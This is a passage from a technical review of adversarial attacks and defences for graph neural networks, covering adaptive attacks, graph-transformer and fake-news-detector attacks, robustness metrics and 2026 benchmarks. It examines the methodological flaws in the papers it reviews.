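4. Repair the gradients. If part of the defence has no useful gradient, replace or remove it while searching for the attack, then restore it for the final test.
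5. Choose a loss that rewards flipped predictions, such as the tanh margin, instead of cross-entropy.
6. Tune the attack's own settings.

The last step can matter a great deal. Metattack simulates the victim's training. When this simulation used the popular Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, the attack did less damage than simply transferring an evasion attack.

The local attacks also included a greedy brute-force search that needs no gradients. It tries every possible link change at the target or its immediate neighbours, runs the defended model each time, and keeps the most damaging change. For a Cora-ML target with four neighbours, this takes roughly 12,400 trials per change. The search adapts to any defence because it measures each change's effect on the defended model. It was often the strongest local attack.

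### SVD-GCN as a worked case

Suppose a graph consists of two separate clusters, each with a hub and ten outer papers that link only to the hub. Its adjacency matrix has rank four, so a rank-four approximation reproduces it exactly. If an attacker links the two hubs, the rank is still four and the approximation keeps the new link at its full weight of 1. If the attacker instead links an outer paper in each cluster, the rank rises to six, and the best rank-four approximation gives the new link a weight of only about 0.22. Nettack's surrogate doesn't use a low-rank approximation, so Nettack wastes changes on links that SVD-GCN will largely remove.

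Backpropagating through the approximation should solve this, but the gradients are unstable. The approximation depends on the matrix's main eigenvectors, and the formula for their derivatives divides by the differences between eigenvalues. If two eigenvalues are 3.00 and 3.01, the formula multiplies one term by 100. If they are equal, the eigenvectors aren't unique, and a tiny change to the graph can change them abruptly.

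Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore replaced the low-rank approximation (LRA) during the search. Let δA be the attacker's changes to the adjacency matrix A. They used

LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA ∘ W,  where W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2

Here ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and P is the projection onto the main eigenvectors of the clean matrix. P_ii lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change involving node i survives. In the example, P_ii is 1 for a hub and 0.1 for an outer paper, so a link between hubs has weight 1 and a link between outer papers has weight 0.1. The weight of 0.1 is not exact, but it correctly identifies the link as a poor choice.

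The attack computes W once from the clean graph, so it does not have to differentiate eigenvectors. FGA and PGD can then follow the gradient with respect to δA. Nettack can use W by adding log W_ij to each link's score, and the brute-force search can skip links with a weight below 0.2. The method assumes that the main eigenvectors change little under attack, which Mujkanovic and colleagues found holds in practice. The attack uses the substitute only to help choose links, and the final test uses the complete SVD-GCN.

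This attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 24% in one of the two main global tests and 9% in the other. Guessing uniformly among the seven topics would give 14%. The attack mostly linked nodes with many neighbours, which changed the broad patterns that SVD-GCN preserves. An earlier adaptive attack by SVD-GCN's own designers did much less damage, even though it produced a matrix full of fractional links that no real graph could have.

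The first working version took three days, compared with half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. Attacking ProGNN required more adjustments. For example, changes computed on one trained copy worked only if the victim model was trained with the same random seed, so the attack had to alternate between several copies trained with different seeds.

### Meta-PGD: poisoning with fractional links

Mujkanovic and colleagues combined Metattack's gradients through training with PGD's ability to revise its choices. They call the result Meta-PGD:

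1. Start with a fractional change for each pair of nodes, sometimes taken from a successful attack on another model.
2. Train the victim on the graph with these fractional changes.
3. Backpropagate the attack loss through the whole of training to find the effect of each change.
4. Adjust the changes and project them back to the budget, as in PGD.
5. Repeat from step 2, then sample 100 ordinary graphs within the budget and keep the most damaging.

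Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not against every defence. Against GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, it worked when it started from a graph that damaged ProGNN, but not when it started from one that damaged a GCN.

### Measuring robustness without choosing a budget

The ranking of two defences may depend on the budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the budget. For each budget, they took the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved with that many changes or fewer, so the curve never rises. They summarised this robustness curve in one number, the area under the curve (AUC).

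For local attacks, they measured this area over the whole range of budgets, since almost every target had flipped by the end. Global attacks keep reducing accuracy as the budget grows, so the range needs a sensible end. They stop where a defender would do better to discard the graph and use a neural network that reads only the features (an MLP). The relative AUC (RAUC) is

RAUC = ∫₀^{b₀} ( c(b) − a_MLP ) db

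where c(b) is accuracy at budget b, a_MLP is the accuracy of the MLP, and b₀ is the budget at which the two are equal. They then scale the result so that 0% matches the MLP and 100% is perfect accuracy.

A percentage fall in RAUC is not the same as a fall in accuracy. Suppose a defence starts at 82% accuracy, the MLP has 62%, and a non-adaptive attack brings the defence down to 62% in a straight line at a budget of 10% of the links. Before scaling, the area between the defence's accuracy curve and the MLP's is ½ · 20 · 10 = 100. If an adaptive attack brings the defence down to 62% in a straight line at a budget of 6%, the area is 60, which is 40% smaller. But with 5% of the links changed, the defence still has about 65% accuracy under the adaptive attack and 72% under the non-adaptive one, a difference of about seven points.

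Another defence might start at 70% and reach 62% only at a budget of 15%. Its area would also be 60, but it would be the worse choice if attacks were rare or small. The measure assumes that the attacker changes only links. If features can change too, the MLP is no longer a safe fallback, and Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest comparing with label propagation, which ignores features.

### What the adaptive attacks found

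Adaptive attacks lowered these areas by an average of 40% compared with non-adaptive ones. The drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. The non-adaptive global attacks were probably stronger than those in most earlier papers, because the attack chosen for each budget was the one that had done the most damage to a GCN.

Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under global attacks, and SVD-GCN was by far the worst. Most of the others were about as robust as the GCN. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in some settings, though less than their original papers reported. GRAND did better on CiteSeer than on Cora-ML, so its advantage may not carry over to other graphs.

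Mujkanovic and colleagues also tested one defence on OGB-arXiv, where most of the seven would not run. The defence was a version of Jaccard-GCN that filters by cosine similarity. In a test with a single random seed, it did somewhat better than a GCN under a non-adaptive attack and slightly worse under an adaptive one.

Better attacks might lower any of these figures further, which weakens the comparison with the GCN. However, many researchers have spent years attacking GCNs, while the adaptive attacks on the defences were new. The GCN's figure is therefore probably closer to its true robustness, and the defences may be even weaker than they appear.

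The strongest attacks differed between defences. Those on GNNGuard added links between nodes with very similar features, presumably to get past its filter, and deleted more links than attacks on most other models. Those on SVD-GCN added links between well-connected nodes. A single attack is therefore unlikely to reveal the weaknesses of every defence.

### A set of perturbed graphs as a quick test

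The team also applied the strongest global attack on each model to all the others. The attack designed for a model was the most effective against it in 15 of 16 cases, but attacks designed for other models, especially ProGNN, often did considerable damage. For poisoning, the combination of the attacks designed for RGCN and ProGNN was nearly as effective as the best transferred attack on every model.

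They therefore published the altered graphs as a "unit test", a term from software engineering for a quick automatic check. A researcher can run a new defence on these graphs without designing an attack. If the defence loses its advantage on any of them, it isn't robust in the worst case.

Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the graphs contain attacks on other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues give the example of SVD-GCN, which an attack designed for it breaks completely. If SVD-GCN had been invented after the collection appeared, and no graphs in it had been made to attack SVD-GCN, the defence would still have partly passed. The collection is also public and covers only two citation networks, so a designer could unintentionally tune a defence to these graphs.

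### Graph transformers

Most of the models discussed so far pass information along links. A graph transformer lets every node take information directly from every other node, and uses positional encodings to describe each node's position in the graph. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2025) developed the first adaptive attacks on graph transformers and used them to test five models: Graphormer, SAN, GRIT, GPS and Polynormer.

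The difficulty is again the gradients. Graphormer, for example, looks up a vector z for each possible number of links, so it has no vector for a node with 4.3 links. PGD and PR-BCD need such a vector because they search over fractional links. Foth and colleagues interpolate between the two nearest vectors, which here gives 0.7 · z₄ + 0.3 · z₅.

Graphormer also uses the shortest distance between each pair of nodes. For this distance, they set the length of a fractional link to one divided by its weight, so a full link still counts as one step, but a link with weight 0.1 counts as ten and rarely creates a shortcut. They require every substitute to match the original model on ordinary graphs, change smoothly between them, and add little computation.

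On CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs, changing 1% of the links reduced Graphormer's accuracy from 77.9% to 52.6%, while a random baseline reduced it to 66.5%. Using only one of the two substitutes at a time lowered accuracy further, down to 46.8%. Evaluators should therefore try several versions of an attack, since imitating the model more completely doesn't necessarily make the attack stronger.

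### Adding retweets to a news story

Foth and colleagues also attacked fake-news detectors. Each graph has a news story as its root and the users who retweeted it as the other nodes, and the model classifies the whole graph as fake or real news. The gossipcop dataset covers celebrity news and averages 58 nodes per graph, while politifact covers political news and averages 131.

The attacker adds users from other stories' graphs without changing the original retweets. The result must still be a valid retweet tree. Because the added users are real, their features need no optimisation and can't take impossible values, unlike the feature vectors in most injection attacks.

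The search gives each candidate user a probability of being in the graph. If the candidate's links have weights A_ij and lead to nodes with probabilities p_j, its own probability is

p_i = 1 − Π_j (1 − A_ij · p_j)

A user with a single link of weight 0.3 to someone already in the tree has a probability of 0.3, and the transformer gives that user 0.3 of the usual weight. The attack reduced Graphormer's accuracy on gossipcop to 38.0% with this step and to 53.5% without it.

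The table gives accuracy in percent when the number of links the attacker may add is 10% of the number in the graph. The adaptive attack uses all the substitutes described for each model.

| Model and dataset | No attack | Random baseline | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer, politifact | 92.0 | 85.0 | 67.0 |
| Graphormer, gossipcop | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| GRIT, politifact | 98.0 | 76.0 | 34.5 |
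| GRIT, gossipcop | 84.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| SAN, politifact | 86.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 |
| SAN, gossipcop | 98.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

Each test used 50 graphs, so a single story changes the accuracy by two percentage points. GRIT's results may be in the wrong columns, since the other two models were more accurate on gossipcop than on politifact.

Foth and colleagues report that an attack budget of 2%, about one added retweet for an average gossipcop story, can halve the accuracy of some of these models. Random additions caused more than half of Graphormer's lost accuracy on gossipcop, so an attacker might do serious harm without knowing the model. An ordinary GCN was considerably more robust than some of the transformers.

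SAN could be much less robust than it looks in these results. On gossipcop, the random baseline did more damage than the adaptive attack, so the adaptive search must have missed changes that random sampling found. On a dataset of Reddit discussions, an attack transferred from a GCN also did more damage to SAN than the adaptive attack designed for it. Foth and colleagues suggest that SAN's substitute, which approximates eigenvectors, may make the gradients noisy.

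The attack would also be hard to catch with the homophily measure described earlier. No altered test graph scored below the training minimum, so a filter set at that minimum would remove none of them. But the experiment assumes that the attacker can inspect the detector and make suitable users retweet the story. In practice the attacker would have to hijack, hire or imitate those accounts, and the budget counts only the links.

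Graphormer was one of the least robust models before adversarial training, which made it far more robust than a GCN trained in the same way. The GCN hardly benefited. Foth and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's ability to learn which nodes to attend to, while the links fix a GCN's weights for its neighbours. Training Graphormer this way takes a lot of computation, because the model has to recompute its positional encodings for every altered graph.

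### Simple training changes and specialised defences

A 2026 journal article by Ai, Zhu and colleagues, *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, asks whether a small change to training can replace a specialised defence. It proposes two:

- Progressive structural training (PST) starts with a random subset of the links and adds more in stages, usually four. Each stage continues from the weights of the previous one.
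- Structural fine-tuning (SF) first trains the GNN without any links, then trains it on the full graph for only three to five rounds. An extra loss term encourages it to learn from the links during those rounds.

Both methods are based on the idea that an attack does the most damage when the model learns from the altered links and the original features together, so they have the model learn something useful before it sees all the altered links.

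The table gives accuracy in percent after Metattack changed a number of links equal to 20% of those in the graph. EvenNet is a specialised defence that ignores neighbours an odd number of links away.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 64.2 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| GCN with PST | 81.1 | 69.8 | 84.8 |
| GCN with SF | 79.4 | 73.7 | 84.5 |
| RGCN | 70.7 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| GNNGuard | 72.1 | 62.7 | 77.8 |
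| Jaccard-GCN | 75.2 | 66.5 | 70.5 |
| EvenNet | 78.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |

The simple methods matched or beat most of the specialised ones and trained much faster. They compared less well on larger graphs attacked with PR-BCD. With 10% of the links changed in OGB-arXiv, a GCN had an accuracy of 29.5%, which rose to 43.2% with PST and 41.5% with SF. Soft Medoid GDC, a method related to Soft-Median-GDC, reached 45.4%, but its clean accuracy was more than nine points lower than the GCN's.

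Ai and colleagues say they consider a white-box attacker with complete knowledge of the victim. But in the article's main text they describe no attack designed for PST or SF, and don't specify whether they ran PR-BCD on each defended model or only on a GCN. The gains under Metattack may be especially misleading. In Zügner and Günnemann's test, most of Metattack's damage came from the weights the victim learned, and SF avoids this kind of damage because it learns most of its weights before it receives the links.

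An adaptive attacker could choose changes that still do harm after such training. Against SF, the attacker could apply Metattack or Meta-PGD to the fine-tuning stage. Backpropagating through that stage should take little compute because it lasts only a few rounds. Until someone tries this, the results show only that PST and SF are good defences against existing attacks. That is useful to a practitioner, but it doesn't show that they are robust in the worst case.

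### Do newer defences face adaptive attacks?

Some defences are now tested against attacks designed for them, though not always in the main experiments. *RGDM* (2026) generates synthetic graph structures to help train another defence, SG-GSR. In its main experiments, the attack comes first and the defence responds to the altered graph, as is usual. An appendix adds an attacker who knows about RGDM and alters the final graph on which SG-GSR trains. RGDM still improved robustness in that test.

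However, this attacker acts after RGDM has generated its structures. A real attacker would more likely alter the original graph, and might try to make RGDM generate harmful structures from it. Attacking the final graph doesn't test that. The paper says its gains apply to the tested attacks at one budget and do not certify robustness against arbitrary white-box attacks.

*GPromptShield* (2026) still describes adaptive attacks as a proposed new standard, four years after Mujkanovic and colleagues recommended them. It argues that defences should stop relying on properties chosen by hand, and discusses earlier work that trained a detector on links generated by attacks. A learned detector also needs an adaptive test, because an attacker who knows how the detector works can search for harmful links that it accepts. Also in 2026, Ngo and colleagues repeated the warning about unreliable evaluations.

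### Upper and lower bounds

An attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, whereas a certificate gives a lower bound because it is a proof that no permitted change can alter a particular prediction.

In the first worked example, the scores of the target and its two neighbours sum to 1.2, and a fake paper can score no lower than −1. After one injection, the mean is at least 0.2/4 = 0.05, whatever the attacker writes. This certifies the prediction against one fake paper. Two fake papers that each score −1 flip it, so for this small model the two bounds meet, and the attacker needs exactly two fake papers.

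For a real GNN, the number of predictions that survive an attack is rarely the same as the number a certificate can prove robust. A certificate can't check every altered graph, so it usually relies on an easier calculation that allows for more damage than an attacker could do, and this leaves some robust predictions unproven. If an attack flips 60 of 100 targets and a certificate covers 15, then between 15 and 40 targets can withstand every permitted attack. Stronger attacks would narrow this range from the top and tighter certificates from the bottom.

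Certificates also cover only specific kinds of change. Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate for GCNs covers changes to the graph's links, and Sabanayagam and colleagues' 2025 certificate covers poisoned labels. Neither kind of proof would by itself cover an attacker who injects papers or rewrites an abstract.

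## Benchmarks and the choices that change their results

Teams that propose attacks and defences usually choose their own graphs, targets and budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. A benchmark tests many methods under one set of rules, but those rules affect the results and can determine which method performs best.

### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

Zheng, Zou and colleagues introduced the *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB) in 2021, which they describe as the first attempt at a benchmark for attacks on graph models. It covers evasion attacks on inductive models, so the victim model trains on clean data without the test nodes. They rejected the transductive rules of the KDD Cup 2020 because defenders could memorise the genuine test nodes and then recognise the injected ones.

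The attacker has the whole graph and every label except those of the test nodes, but doesn't know the victim model or its defence. The attacker may make a limited number of queries. In one scenario, the attacker may change a fixed share of the edges. In the other, the attacker may inject a limited number of nodes, each with a limited number of links and with feature entries in a set range. Defenders may use any method, but don't know which edges or nodes the attacker has changed or added.

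GRB has five graphs, ranging from a version of Cora with 2,680 papers to grb-aminer, an academic network with 659,574 nodes. To choose test nodes, Zheng and colleagues ranked all nodes by their number of links, dropped 5% at each end, and split the rest into three equal groups called easy, medium and hard to attack. They then drew test nodes from each group.

GRB ranks attacks and defences on public leaderboards. To score a defence, it sorts the defence's accuracies under the attacks from lowest to highest and weights the i-th by 1/i². With five attacks and the clean graph, the lowest accuracy gets 67% of the weight, so good results against weak attacks can't make up for one failure. On grb-aminer, for example, an undefended GAT had an average accuracy of 64.5%, but its weighted score was 59.4% because the injection attack TDGIA reduced its accuracy to 56.6%.

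Two results on the published leaderboard for grb-aminer reappeared in later work. First, the easy nodes, which have few links, were the most vulnerable. TDGIA lowered average accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on them, 1.9 on the medium nodes and 0.5 on the hard ones. Second, injecting random nodes ranked third of the five attacks, slightly ahead of two that used gradients. Those two lowered average accuracy by only 0.8 points, so using gradients helped very little.

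GRB covers only node classification on graphs with one type of node and link. It omits targeted attacks and poisoning, and doesn't compare homophilic graphs with heterophilic ones. All its injection attacks are embedding-level.

### How the 2026 benchmark works

Ngo and colleagues designed their benchmark, published in May 2026, to cover targeted attacks, poisoning and heterophilic graphs. By their count it took more than 453,000 training runs. It uses Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed, OGB-arXiv and two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages, Chameleon and Squirrel. The attacks change only links in the main experiments. For each victim model, the procedure is as follows:

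1. Divide the nodes at random into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Do this five times.
2. For each division, train the victim with many combinations of settings and keep the one with the best accuracy on clean validation nodes. For a GCN there are 2,187 combinations.
3. Choose 50 test nodes that the tuned victim classifies correctly: the ten with the most links, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the largest margin over the next class, the ten with the smallest margin, and ten at random.
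4. Attack each target separately with a budget of one to five link changes. Attacks that need a surrogate use a tuned one, whose architecture stays the same whatever the victim.
5. Test the trained victim on the altered graph to measure evasion. Then retrain the victim on that graph and test again to measure poisoning. Restore the original graph before attacking the next target.
6. Repeat the test three times for each division, so that each result covers 750 attacks.

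OGB-arXiv is an exception, with only one division of the data.

The fifth step may overstate the effect of poisoning because the procedure has no control that retrains the victim on the clean graph. Retraining can change a prediction even if the graph stays the same, especially for the ten targets that the victim only just classified correctly.

### A baseline that beats optimised attacks

The naive baseline, L¹D-RND, doesn't need labels either. For each change, it randomly adds or removes a link. To add one, it samples nodes that aren't linked to the target and connects the target to the one with the most links. To remove one, it samples the target's original neighbours and disconnects the one whose features, added to those of its own neighbours, have the largest total absolute value.

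The table gives the percentage of Cora targets that each attack misled by evasion, with one and two changes. GNNGuard and GRAND are defences.

| Attack | GCN, 1 | GCN, 2 | GNNGuard, 1 | GNNGuard, 2 | GRAND, 1 | GRAND, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 34.1 | 63.5 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 49.6 | 6.8 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 30.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 53.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 14.4 | 21.7 |
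| SGA | 26.3 | 44.7 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

The baseline was much weaker than the optimised attacks against the GCN, as would be expected because the GCN gives a low weight to neighbours with many links. But it was the best attack against the GRAND defence in 26 of 30 tests on the three homophilic graphs. With five changes, it misled GRAND on 72.0% of Cora targets, compared with 32.1% for the undefended GCN.

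An evaluator who ran only the optimised attacks would have missed this and concluded that GRAND was robust. Those attacks were all computed on surrogates that aren't much like GRAND. GRAND spreads features over up to eight steps, so a single link to a well-connected node might bring in features from a large part of the graph, although Ngo and colleagues don't test this explanation. They suggest that, in general, defences designed for optimised attacks may not handle simple changes.

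When attacks made two or more changes against undefended models, Nettack was the strongest in 36 of 48 comparisons on the homophilic graphs. PR-BCD did best when the victim was a GCN, like its surrogate, but lost its advantage on other architectures. On Cora with five changes, for example, Nettack misled GraphSAGE on 63.7% of targets, while PR-BCD misled it on 51.1%.

GraphSAGE was the most robust of the undefended models overall. Nettack caused it to misclassify an average of 44.8% of targets in the evasion tests. Wu and colleagues had called GraphSAGE highly vulnerable, but they measured accuracy after an attack, which, unlike the misclassification rate, also depends on clean accuracy.

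GNNGuard was the best defence on the homophilic graphs. It misclassified 5.5% of targets after one change and 17.6% after five, averaged over the attacks and both attack stages.

### Heterophilic graphs

The ranking of the attacks changed on the two Wikipedia networks. The table gives the percentage of targets on which each attack misled a GCN by evasion, with one change and with five.

| Attack | Squirrel, 1 | Squirrel, 5 | Chameleon, 1 | Chameleon, 5 |
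|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 24.9 | 71.5 | 21.9 | 66.5 |
| FGA | 62.4 | 71.6 | 62.4 | 61.1 |
| Nettack | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| PR-BCD | 69.9 | 73.1 | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| SGA | 52.0 | 66.8 | 45.5 | 55.3 |

Nettack, the best attack on homophilic graphs, hardly worked on these graphs. The naive baseline succeeded on most of the targets with five changes, so Nettack's search must have missed changes that were available. A researcher who tested a defence on these graphs with Nettack alone would have measured almost perfect robustness even without the defence.

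With one change, the baseline's result on Squirrel had a mean of 24.9% and a standard deviation of 33 points, so the baseline must have failed almost completely in some runs and done very well in others.

Ngo and colleagues conclude that the first change does more harm on heterophilic graphs and that further changes add more harm on homophilic ones. On undefended models, the average misclassification rate with one change was 34.0% on heterophilic graphs and 27.8% on homophilic ones. With five changes, the rates were 46.9% and 52.2%, respectively. But the graphs also differ in other ways, including the number of links per node. Based on the listed numbers of nodes and edges, the average page has about 83 links in Squirrel and 32 in Chameleon, which are heterophilic, while the average paper in Cora, which is homophilic, has about four. Isolating the effect of homophily would require graphs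 with similar numbers of links per node.

### Why zero errors can be a failure

On Chameleon, every attack against GNNGuard had a misclassification rate of exactly zero at every budget, because GNNGuard's similarity filter had cut every link in the graph. Each page's prediction then depended only on the page's own features, so adding or removing links could not affect it.

The misclassification rate does not reflect this loss of accuracy because it leaves out nodes that the victim model already got wrong. Suppose one model classifies 60 of 100 pages correctly and an attack flips a fifth of those predictions, leaving 48 correct. Another model ignores the links, classifies 30 pages correctly and loses none of them. Its misclassification rate is zero, but it is much less useful than the first model, even when the first model is under attack. A model that gave every page the same label would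 also have a misclassification rate of zero.

Ngo and colleagues recognise the problem and describe GNNGuard as fragile on heterophilic graphs. An evaluation can expose such cases by reporting accuracy before and after the attack, along with the share of links the defence keeps. It should also include a network that ignores links by design, because a defence that is no more accurate than this network has gained nothing from the graph.

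### Time and memory on OGB-arXiv

On OGB-arXiv, only three of the attacks and two victim models completed the full test within the 120-hour limit. The table gives the percentage of targets that evasion attacks caused the models to misclassify.

| Attack | GCN, 1 change | GCN, 5 changes | GraphSAGE, 1 change | GraphSAGE, 5 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
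| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |

SGA was the best attack at every budget, and the baseline beat PR-BCD on GraphSAGE in most comparisons. Geisler and colleagues had found PR-BCD stronger than SGA. The difference may depend on PR-BCD's settings, since a random block of node pairs from a graph this large may contain few good links for a particular target.

FGA and PGD ran out of memory. Nettack fit in memory but took about 21 minutes to find one change for one target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. SGA took about half a second per target once its surrogate was trained, and PR-BCD took 13 seconds.

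These limits affect the evidence as well as the attacker. An attacker with only one target could easily wait 21 minutes for a slow attack to finish. But an evaluator needs to test hundreds of targets at several budgets, so results on larger graphs leave out the most thorough attacks. Large graphs may appear robust partly because the attacks that can run on them are weak.

### Which nodes the evaluator attacks

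Many papers use the targets from the original Nettack experiments: ten with large margins, ten with small ones and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues added the two groups chosen by number of links, which lowered the misclassification rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and by 15.0 on PubMed. The largest reported drop was about 26 points, for PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three changes.

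The next table shows why. It gives the percentage of targets that evasion attacks caused models to misclassify, averaged over three attacks (Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD) and four undefended models.

| Target's links | Cora | CiteSeer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 15 | 18 | 1 |

The decline is not perfectly regular, and the results for well-connected nodes vary a lot between runs. But the pattern is strong enough that the choice of targets can change an attack's overall success rate substantially. If an attack misleads 90% of poorly connected targets and 10% of well-connected ones, its success rate is 50% when half the targets are poorly connected and 74% when 80% are.

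The new mixture is also unrepresentative. The ten best-connected nodes make up a fifth of the targets but only a tiny part of the graph. Of the five groups, only the random one gives an unbiased estimate for all correctly classified test nodes, so results for each group are more useful than one average.

### Fixed and relative budgets

Well-connected nodes resist attacks partly because the benchmark counts changed edges by number, not as a share of a node's existing links. Five edges are 25% of the links of a node with 20 neighbours but 250% for a node with two. An attacker with five changes can delete both links of the node with two neighbours and still add three new ones.

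In the worked example from the first section, flipping the target with two neighbours took two fake papers, and flipping the target with 20 took nine. Those are 100% and 45% of the targets' original numbers of links. If the budget is half the target's original number of links, the attacker can add one fake paper to the first target, which is too few, and ten to the second, which is enough. The attack then flips only the well-connected target, even though that takes more fake papers.

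A fixed budget makes sense when each link takes the attacker the same effort. For example, a spammer may have to persuade real users to accept each friend request, so a target with many friends takes more effort to attack. A relative budget makes more sense when the limit is meant to keep the attack unnoticed, since ten new links are less conspicuous on an account with 500 than on one with three. Reporting success against both the number of changes and their share of the target's links would show how much of the difference comes from the budget.

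Under either kind of budget, the links added in some successful attacks on poorly connected papers may have changed the best possible answer as well as the model's prediction, as happened in the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues.

Ngo and colleagues suggest that defences should concentrate on nodes with few links. This is sensible if each link is equally hard for an attacker to change. But a node's vulnerability does not depend only on its number of links. In Squirrel, where nodes have many links on average, a single change made a GCN misclassify most targets.

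### Tuning the victim

Many earlier experiments used victim models with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues compared such models with tuned ones and found that the misclassification rate differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, with individual differences ranging from a 16-point fall to a 19-point rise. The tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and CiteSeer but sometimes more robust on PubMed, especially for GraphSAGE.

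The effect also differed between attacks. Against GIN and GraphSAGE, tuning the victim lowered the baseline's success rate by about nine points on average and worsened its average rank by 2.7 places. Leaving the victim untuned can therefore change which attack looks best and how dangerous all of them look.

The benchmark uses the settings that give the best accuracy on clean data, as a practitioner unaware of an attack would. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead tuned each defence to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy. A defence could easily do better under their procedure, since two settings with the same clean accuracy may differ in robustness.

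The benchmark also tuned the methods unequally. It tried 4,374 combinations of settings for GRAND, 48 for GNNGuard and six for Jaccard-GCN. Some methods have fewer settings to adjust, but a defence tested with only six combinations had less chance of reaching its best result.

Ngo and colleagues criticise GOttack, an attack that four of them created, for using fixed victim settings, not repeating random splits and leaving well-connected nodes out of its targets. They make similar criticisms of the other attacks.

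### Errors in the benchmark paper

The paper contains several inconsistencies, and some of them affect how to read its results:

- The abstract mentions eight defences, but the main text mentions nine and the results cover nine.
- One of the "seven widely used attacks" is the new baseline, L¹D-RND.
- The pseudocode records a success when the victim still classifies the target correctly, which is the wrong way round. The results use the intended definition. Otherwise GNNGuard's score on Chameleon would have been 100% instead of zero.
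- Some standard deviations are fractions while the means beside them are percentages. Nettack's result against a GCN on Cora appears as 29.60 ± 0.05 in one table and 29.60 ± 5.19 in another. The second is correct, so the differences between the leading attacks are less certain than the first suggests.
- The detailed counts add up to 432,560 training runs instead of 453,461. Part of the difference is 14,151 combinations of settings that the total counts as if they were runs.
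- The main text describes poisoning as easier to defend against than evasion. With one change, however, poisoning caused more errors in 36 of 41 combinations of defence and graph.
- The main text calls RUNG the best defence on heterophilic graphs because attacks rarely mislead it. An appendix treats the same low rates as evidence that RUNG fails there.

The last contradiction matters most to someone choosing a defence. A low misclassification rate is good if the model is also accurate on the clean graph, but the GNNGuard result shows why the rate alone isn't enough to judge a defence. RUNG's advantage also depends on the attack stage. On the two heterophilic graphs, its average misclassification rate with one change was about 1.5% for evasion and 13% for poisoning.

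### Limited knowledge or the worst case?

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most defences, including most of the same kind as GNNGuard, lost their advantage once attacks were designed against them. GNNGuard does very well in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, who exclude fully adaptive attacks because they want to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's method. These results are compatible because the attackers in Ngo and colleagues' benchmark don't know about GNNGuard's filter, whereas adaptive attackers do.

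The new benchmark includes one partial test of adaptation. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the version that used a GCN surrogate. This is weak evidence that the defences would survive a determined attacker, because running an existing attack on the defended model may leave out most of the steps that Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend, such as repairing the gradients.

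A limited-knowledge test is most useful to an operator who faces many opportunistic attackers with standard tools. It is less useful if the defence is public or the attacker can experiment with it. Zheng and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on a secret design. They conclude that a general defence should still offer some protection when attackers know part of how it works.

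Most of the limited-knowledge attackers in the 2026 benchmark still have the entire graph and the training labels, and all of them can delete other people's links. This setting is more realistic than full access to the model, but few outsiders could get that much information and control.

An operator can use both kinds of test, starting with the one that takes fewer resources. If a defence fails against L¹D-RND, as GRAND did, the operator can rule it out without an adaptive attack. A defence that passes still needs to be tested with attacks designed against it before anyone relies on it against an informed opponent.

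### Attacks that leave accuracy unchanged

All the results above count wrong predictions. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes the model's confidence without changing its predicted label. The benchmarks would record this attack as a complete failure, but it could still do harm. For example, if a fraud detector's confidence in a correct "fraud" label falls from 99% to 60%, the case may go to a human reviewer instead of triggering an automatic block.

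A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, its gap is 0.10.

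The attack, UGCA, has full access to the model and changes only links at the target. It uses gradients to push the class probabilities towards equality, which lowers the model's confidence. It avoids links that are likely to flip the label, and tries to restore the label if it flips anyway. At each step it keeps several promising versions of the graph.

In a test of 100 attacks, UGCA lowered confidence by an average of 0.364 and always kept the label. A version of FGA lowered it by 0.285 but succeeded in only 76 cases. As with L¹D-RND, much of the damage needed no optimisation, since randomly changing the target's links lowered confidence by 0.237, about two-thirds as much as UGCA, and also succeeded every time.

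The effect on ECE varied widely. On PubMed with temperature scaling, a standard calibration method, ECE was 0.074 under a simple version of the attack and 0.135 under the full one. The clean model's ECE, reported in another table, was 0.055. On Cora with DCGC, a calibration method that adjusts the weights of links, ECE was about 0.028 under both versions.

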